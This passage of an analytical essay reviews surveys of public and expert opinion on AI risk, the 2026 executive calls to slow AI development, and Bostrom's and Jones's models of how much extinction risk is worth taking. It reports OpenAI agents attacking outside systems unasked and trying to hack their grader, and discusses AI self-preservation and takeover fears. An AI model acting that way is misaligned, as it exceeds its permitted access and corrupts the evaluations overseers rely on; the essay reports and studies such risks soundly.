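People might also be more hopeful because they weigh risk and benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues had participants in Germany each judge 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. With risk held constant, statements rated one standard deviation higher in benefit scored 0.71 standard deviations higher in overall value. With benefit held constant, statements rated one standard deviation higher in risk scored 0.50 lower. Benefit predicted people's overall judgment about 1.4 times as strongly as risk did. Whether people expected a statement to come true made no significant difference.

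The same researchers ran a much smaller comparison, with about fifty participants in Germany and sixty in China. The Germans again gave benefit far more weight than risk, while the Chinese gave the two nearly equal weight. Yet the Chinese participants were more optimistic. If that holds for larger samples, Chinese optimism comes from seeing more benefit in AI, not from caring less about its dangers.

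Benefit matters more than personal risk in how Germans judge a list of mostly ordinary applications, according to the German study. Participants rated the risk to themselves. Brauner and colleagues also asked about harm to society but left those answers out of the analysis. A person may see little personal danger in autonomous weapons but a great deal for the world. Companies might take comfort from the result because it seems to imply that a large enough benefit will win people over, but the study can't establish whether this would be true of a technology that might kill everyone.

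### Widespread use and local refusals

People who distrust AI use it anyway. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and in October Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that more than a billion people a month used its Gemini app. Pew Research Center found that the share of U.S. adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, when 24 percent used one every day. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

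People who use AI are almost as worried about it as the general public. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey in which half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48 percent of those who used it daily. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent said that AI products made them nervous and 63 percent expected to use AI tools more in future, so at least a quarter must have said both.

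On 3 November 2026, some voters also had a chance to reject data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Data centres need a great deal of electricity and often water. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures about them in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

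The count exaggerates how united the country is, because measures like these get onto the ballot where people are already angry. Still, voters who reject a data centre may also give up tax revenue and construction jobs, so a vote is stronger evidence than a poll response.

Using ChatGPT is consistent with voting against a data centre. A student who stops using a chatbot loses help with her essay and has no noticeable effect on the development of AI, since the company has more than a billion other users. If she and her neighbours vote down a data centre, they stop its construction and keep their chatbot, because the company can build in another county. Americans were more willing to accept nuclear power in general than a reactor in their own area because its gains and burdens also fell in different places.

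Some AI use is also less voluntary than it looks. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults told Pew in February that they used chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them must have had little choice because of their employers or competitors. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that appear unrequested at the top of search results. People who find today's chatbots useful have not thereby agreed to superintelligence, even if, by Starr's reasoning, billions of people have revealed a preference by putting up with AI's present risks.

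The AI Policy Institute's survey may help explain the votes on data centres. When the only alternative was a local data centre with no rules on AI, 57 percent of likely voters preferred a ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety and transparency rules, with protections against extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. Those rules would not save water or lower electricity bills, so some people seem to oppose data centres because they are the one part of the AI industry that they can vote on locally. The rest of the drop may only show, again, that people prefer whichever option sounds moderate.

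### Catastrophe beside jobs, bills and privacy

Americans treat most dangers of AI as serious when pollsters ask about them one at a time. About eight in ten told the Associated Press and NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and a smaller majority said so of limiting environmental damage. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66 percent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 61 percent considered mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. In February, 71 percent told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure.

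Ratings like these do not rank the dangers, because a person can call every one of them very important. Unprompted answers are a better sign of what is on people's minds. In February Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI they thought of. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, and 1 percent something to do with jobs. This method can miss serious worries, though, because they don't always come to mind first. When Pew asked directly about job losses four months later, 71 percent expected them.

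In a 2026 Gallup poll, 79 percent of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Nearly as many are concerned about human survival, but they see extinction as something that might happen, whereas they already expect job losses. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, whose main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

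His remark suggests one reason concern about catastrophe has so far affected what people do less than what they tell pollsters. A town can vote on a data centre, and a union can bargain over automation. But no ballot in November 2026 asked whether anybody should build superintelligence, so the measures that appeared can't show how voters would have answered.

Most Americans also doubt that the people who do decide will act in their interest. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, 78 percent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78 percent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71 percent also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. In February, 67 percent told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI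 effectively. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither political party to handle AI, a larger share than preferred either one.

Party loyalty affects some of this distrust. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. Distrust of the companies was 59 percent in both years, and it may be harder to change than fear of the technology. Europeans who had just been misled about beef were not ready to believe even accurate statements from the same officials about soybeans.

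## What researchers, executives and officials think about advanced AI

The elites with the most influence over AI disagree sharply. Some of the gravest warnings of 2026 came from executives whose companies were building the most powerful models, but President Trump said such warnings were exaggerated. In the most recent large surveys, AI researchers mostly had other worries.

### What worries researchers most

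*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers, run by University College London. It covers 4,260 replies from people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. When asked in an open question what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3 percent named existential risk, a category for catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. More named malicious use (11 percent), other misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or jobs (7 percent).

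The figure of 3 percent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They put worries about keeping AI under human control (4 percent) in a separate category, and did the same for advanced AI, general fears about safety, and people losing power over their own lives. Adding all of these together gives 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. That total is too high, because some answers fell into two or three categories and some of the people who mentioned advanced AI were merely interested in it. The true share is probably between 3 and 12 percent, so most researchers were mainly thinking of something else.

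The sample is also limited, because only about 5 percent of the 99,516 people invited completed the survey. Respondents answered in June and July 2024, two years before the events that alarmed AI executives, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### What happens when a survey asks for a probability

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of the respondents answered 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

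The same respondents could have produced both surveys' results. A hundred researchers might each think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90 percent chance that it will spread misinformation widely during elections. Their typical answer would be 5 percent if a pollster asked for the probability of extinction, but if asked for their greatest worry, all of them might say misinformation, and none would appear to care about extinction.

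Still, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone alive is an expected loss of some 400 million lives. Someone who believed the 5 percent figure as firmly as a doctor believes an operation's death rate would find it hard to worry more about fake news. Many respondents probably meant something looser, such as "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Answers to AI Impacts' survey depended on how the questions were worded. Respondents asked about the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI gave a median answer of 5 percent. Another group, asked only about a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Forecasts of progress also changed with the wording. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully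 automatable until 2116.

Critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading them. He thought they reflected the views of people who already expected doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually surpass humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't describe how it might happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who promote concern about existential risk.

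Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the danger is real, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. Her reply is a good defence of asking the question, but the answers are still imprecise. Researchers who build image classifiers aren't trained to forecast the end of civilisation, and Dietterich doubted that many had done a careful risk analysis before answering.

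O'Donovan and his colleagues describe their 3 percent as a corrective to speculative worries about AI. This goes further than their question allows, since it asked about people's greatest worry, and people may think lesser worries are serious too. In the AI Impacts survey, about two-thirds of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. This may be the survey's most useful result because it shows, without relying on exact probabilities, that a researcher can expect AI to go well and still think it might go disastrously.

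### Why experts disagree

Individual experts' estimates of catastrophe run from almost zero to 99 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them to find out why. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including several about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The average ratings differed widely:

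| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

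Field found that beliefs about AI came in two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that AGI should be built soon. Those who thought of AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and therefore have a reason to resist being switched off. They wanted AGI to be built later or never.

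The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety theory. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The idea is that an AI with almost any goal would seek power and self-preservation, because both help it achieve other things. Field writes in the summary that only 21 percent had heard of the idea, which doesn't fit the more detailed results. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts.

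This would help if ignorance made experts complacent, but experts who already find the danger implausible may see little reason to read about it. Safety researchers, for their part, were less familiar with some of the mathematics of machine learning. The sample was small, only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

The first two rows of the table suggest a simpler reason for the disagreement: many experts didn't think AGI was coming. O'Donovan and his colleagues cite another survey in which 76 percent of 475 members of Dietterich's association thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. Someone who expects no AGI for a century can reasonably ignore the question of how to switch it off. This part of the disagreement should shrink as AI improves, but people could argue about self-preservation for much longer.

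### Experts expect more benefit than the public does

Experts and the public differ more over AI's benefits than over its dangers. The table combines the UCL survey with a 2023 government survey of the British public, and adds the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with American adults.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks (UCL) | 87% | 57% |
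| Risks outweigh the benefits (UCL) | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives (UCL) | under 1% | 36% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years (Pew) | 56% | 17% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs (Pew) | 73% | 23% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 39% | 64% |

When O'Donovan and his colleagues asked about harms, researchers and the British public chose the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries, but British researchers answered much like the others.

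In a German survey, Brauner and colleagues found that people gave benefit more weight than risk when judging AI. They also put the same statements to 119 academic experts, who saw less risk and more benefit than the public did and gave risk even less weight in their overall judgment. People who like a technology often think it safe as well as useful, and the experts' answers could fit that pattern. But in a separate study of 2,352 AI scientists, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public, so many scientists seem to judge risk and benefit separately.

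AI experts are making predictions about society, where their advantage over the public is smaller. An engineer knows far more than a truck driver about how a self-driving truck works, but not necessarily about what will happen to truck drivers. In the dispute over GM food, by contrast, scientists could point to studies of crops that people had already eaten. AI experts also earn their living from the technology, and those who worked in companies were the most likely to tell the UCL team that the public worried too much.

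The researchers were closer to the critics of AI on fairness. Large majorities worried that AI's harms and benefits would be spread unevenly. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. A majority thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research, though very few doubted that the work could do good.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

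In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that the company did so because Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code and might soon be able to design its own successors. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each model helps to build a better one, AI could advance faster than people can check it.

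A large group of OpenAI's agents then attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI threatened humanity.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents' attack might have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

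- each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting. He thought the pause that campaigners had demanded in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and that an extra year or two would be far more useful now. This is reasonable as a point about research, but he overlooked that a pause would probably have been politically easier to arrange before companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the race.

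Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not support calls for a coordinated approach. He argued that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since it faced "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed an AI agent by several months without demanding that its rivals do the same, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He also wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of racing towards self-improving AI. Jensen Huang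 of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, went further and said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

Liability is a good incentive against ordinary harms but a much weaker one against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Antitrust law gave Zuckerberg a stronger legal reason to avoid a joint slowdown, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lawsuit against four of Meta's rivals based on this argument. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

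### What the companies have done since

By the end of November Anthropic had taken more visible steps than its rivals. It had begun working with embedded evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of help from AI. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel announcing that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

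Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's two weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the two-week wait an experiment that Anthropic might extend. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In September he had thought that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but he now thinks it is more like 85. If Anthropic were six model generations away from superintelligence, the waits would add twelve weeks.

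The delay in training may matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The delay was therefore useful, but it also revealed how much a company that prides itself on caution had left unfixed.

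In August, before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of concerns about cyberattacks. It also decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November. None of this is the coordinated limit on progress that the executives had endorsed, and any of them could legally reverse these steps.

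### Why build something you call dangerous?

Zuckerberg and Huang think the danger of advanced AI is manageable, so their decision to keep developing it is easier to understand than that of Amodei, Altman and Musk. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent, far above the three in a million at which Compton reportedly wanted to stop work on the atomic bomb. There are at least four explanations for why the three continue.

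Executives mention competition most often. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each knows that its rival will take the lead if it slows alone. Each company scores 4 if it races while its rival slows, 3 if both slow, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows while its rival races. A company scores one point more by racing than by slowing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed.

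If executives are caught in this trap, they should welcome rules that bind everyone, and many say they do. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei wants a law that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic's choice of 14 days over 60 is also consistent with this. But while competition explains why companies stay in the race, it doesn't explain why they entered it. The scientists at Trinity also said they were building the bomb because of a rival, Germany, and they continued after it surrendered.

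The belief that they would build AI more safely than others better explains why people join its development. In a 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was probably impossible to stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The two men helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started another AI company in 2023. Each time, people who distrusted the existing developers created a new competitor.

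Amodei (2026) makes the argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He says the danger from AI depends on how people build it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A careful company can therefore reduce the danger, both through its own models and by example. He calls this a "race to the top". According to him, when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

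Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His argument therefore depends on whether the good example outweighs the acceleration, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a prominent commentator on AI, doubts that it does. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and that its idea of good safety is "still woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company could set much the same example from second place, as Amodei partly admits. The anecdote about recruits is plausible evidence that practices spread, but not that they spread fast enough.

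Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, each year of delay means the deaths of people whom AI could have saved, an argument that Nick Bostrom has developed much further. The hope seems sincere, and it comes closer to a utopian ideal than any of the other motives. Large benefits are a reason to build AI eventually, but they favour building it quickly only if waiting would not make it much safer, and Amodei now believes that waiting would.

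Critics see self-interest in Amodei's September essay. When he published it, Anthropic was expecting to sell shares to the public and had reportedly told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not appeal to investors, which would give the leading companies a commercial reason to slow down together.

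Money surely has some influence, but it is almost too flexible as an explanation, because it can account both for an executive who builds quickly to make profits and for one who asks for a slowdown to protect his lead. A better test is whether a company accepts a disadvantage that its rivals don't share. Anthropic's six-week delay and Meta's delay of its agent pass this test in a small way, while the 14-day wait barely passes.

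Deciding how much power Amodei should have does not require knowing his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that his concern may be genuine but argues that this is no reason to let the industry regulate itself. An honest executive facing the payoffs described above would still race. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and he favors slowing down partly to give society time to deliberate. Until a law exists, however, the people whose motives are in doubt decide how fast development proceeds.

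### What officials have said and done

Within a day of the call for a slowdown, Trump said that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also did not want to give up America's lead over China, and by the next day he was insisting that he had not played down the risk. Garekar says Trump's allies dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving.

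The worry about China is a larger version of the trap that the companies describe. Amodei responds that slowing AI development from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, and it is much harder to see how a rival is training a model. Amodei acknowledges that checking compliance would be difficult.

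Trump's actions have been less dismissive than his words. On 29 September he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (His administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Zuckerberg's Meta, Huang's Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It has accepted more checks on AI companies, but no limit on how fast they develop the technology.

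Nick Reese, who once directed policy on emerging technology at the Department of Homeland Security, wants officials to judge AI as they judge airlines. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he told the Associated Press. However, aviation regulators can ground an aircraft after one crash, and they have decades of accident records.

Researchers have paid less attention to officials below the national level. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with some benefits for innovation and infrastructure. Many said they did not know enough to make decisions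 about AI. These answers are now three years old. Local officials have no authority over how a company trains its models, but they have a say in whether it can build a data centre in their town.

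## How much risk people would take for a far better future

If Amodei is right that delaying advanced AI leads to deaths, some risk of disaster might be worth taking to get it sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk. His answer surprised many readers because he had spent much of his career warning that AI could cause human extinction.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe. The Newgate prisoners of 1721 faced a choice more like the one he describes, since their alternative to inoculation was hanging.

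### Forty years against fourteen hundred

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy after the launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This exceeds the current 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

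The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on how much people would gain. If success gave them 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, each would count double and the limit would rise to 67 percent.

A launch with a 96 percent risk of killing everybody passes Bostrom's first test. The whole gain comes from the 4 percent of cases in which people live for many centuries. D'Alembert objected to Bernoulli's use of average lifespan for much the same reason, and the objection is stronger here because the risk is much larger than that of inoculation.

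Bostrom partly allows for this in a later version, in which extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. With a typical figure from health economics, doubling a person's remaining life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as Bostrom thinks most people would. But they would accept a 39 percent chance of immediate death if they otherwise got the doubling, and it is hard to believe that many people would.

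### The cost of waiting

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most attractive option, which is to wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk each year | 10% each year | 50% each year |
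|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year makes the launch two percentage points safer. But in the model one person in forty dies during that year, and four-fifths of those people would have survived a launch, so waiting also kills about 2 percent of people who would otherwise have lived. The two effects balance when the risk is about 19 percent, and from then on it is better to launch. Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if research is very slow, but a short wait removes most of the danger if research is very fast.

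Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The rate is lower than he assumes because most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8 percent, the best delay in the same example is nearly eleven years instead of eight months. The actual best delay would be somewhat shorter, since today's population would age in the meantime, but it would still be years.

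Discounting the future, which means valuing a year of life less the later it comes, also favours waiting. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent, and the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years. Discounting can instead favour acting sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If it would be twice as good, the delay in this example disappears again.

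Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself before anyone releases it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests help only if someone acts on the results. In his model of testing, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence that it is safe, but repeated failures are a strong reason to wait.

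He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. He is more worried about government bans, which might never end or might push the work into secret military programmes. In all, he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several are plausible, but he gives no probabilities, so we can't use them to estimate how much shorter a pause should be.

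### Extra weight for the worst off

People have different amounts to gain from a launch. If success left everyone with 60 years to live, a person who now has 10 years left would gain from any risk below 83 percent, while a person who has 50 years left would gain only if the risk were below 17 percent. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and might see a bigger improvement in their lives.

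Prioritarianism is the view that benefiting people matters more morally the worse off they are. If the old, the sick and the poor are the worst off, their interests count for more and the best launch date moves earlier. Bostrom adds that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

This conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. Someone who dies at 20 arguably suffers a greater misfortune than someone who dies at 80 after a full life. On that view the young deserve the extra weight, and since they have more time to wait, the best date is later. Bostrom replies that life after 70 seems less valuable only because illness so often spoils it, and that superintelligence could cure the illness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month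 of a year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that they are worse off than young people who may never reach their age.

### Consent and future generations

The prioritarian argument gives weight to the interests of the poor and the sick but not to what they say they want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but here a few people would decide whether everyone takes the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

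A defender of Bostrom could answer that a majority that chooses to wait also imposes its choice on others. A woman with terminal cancer who would gladly take the risk loses her only chance if everyone else votes to delay. That loss is real and, for her, final. But a majority that waits can still change its mind later, whereas nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

Critics have objected even more strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people who are alive now. His calculation includes the remaining years they would lose to extinction, but gives no weight to the loss of every later generation. In 2003 Bostrom showed that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He has told critics that he would not endorse the narrower view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks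 it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argues that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a modest concern for future generations is enough to change the result. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In the example with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they could wait almost eleven years instead of eight months, even at Bostrom's high death rate. The risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19.

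Häggström also doubts that existing people want what Bostrom assumes. He expects that most people would be baffled if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, for instance because a grandmother cares about her grandchildren. He thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, since the young also love the old. This does not address the concern Häggström says he has for people not yet born.

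### Unequal gains and other routes to a longer life

Bostrom's simple model gives everyone the same long life. If success instead gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and changed nothing for the rest, the average would be 176 years. A 77 percent risk would then be acceptable by the same test, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each would then come out slightly ahead of not launching, at an average of 42 years. Few people would consider that comparable to surgery. Some critics add that survivors could face fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model includes no outcome worse than death.

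Others suggest that medical research, perhaps helped by less powerful AI, might slow ageing and let people live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a good reason to wait. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the best delay in the earlier example would grow from eight months to almost nine years. He considers even larger improvements in some of his scenarios, but does not estimate how likely they are. In reply to critics, he said that progress against ageing had been slow. He was more hopeful about cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, but said that hardly anyone signs up for it.

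### Why wealth justifies less risk than longer life

The benefit Bostrom weighs against the risk is mostly extra life, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts with extra income. In Jones's first model, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, and society has to choose when to stop using it.

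Typical estimates put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent. The gain is larger at first, but as people grow richer, being alive becomes more valuable compared with having more money, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent from the beginning, and it would be best not to start.

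The stopping point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich a person already is. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before. The results, for a 1 percent annual risk, are very different:

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in income | Total risk of extinction |
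|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
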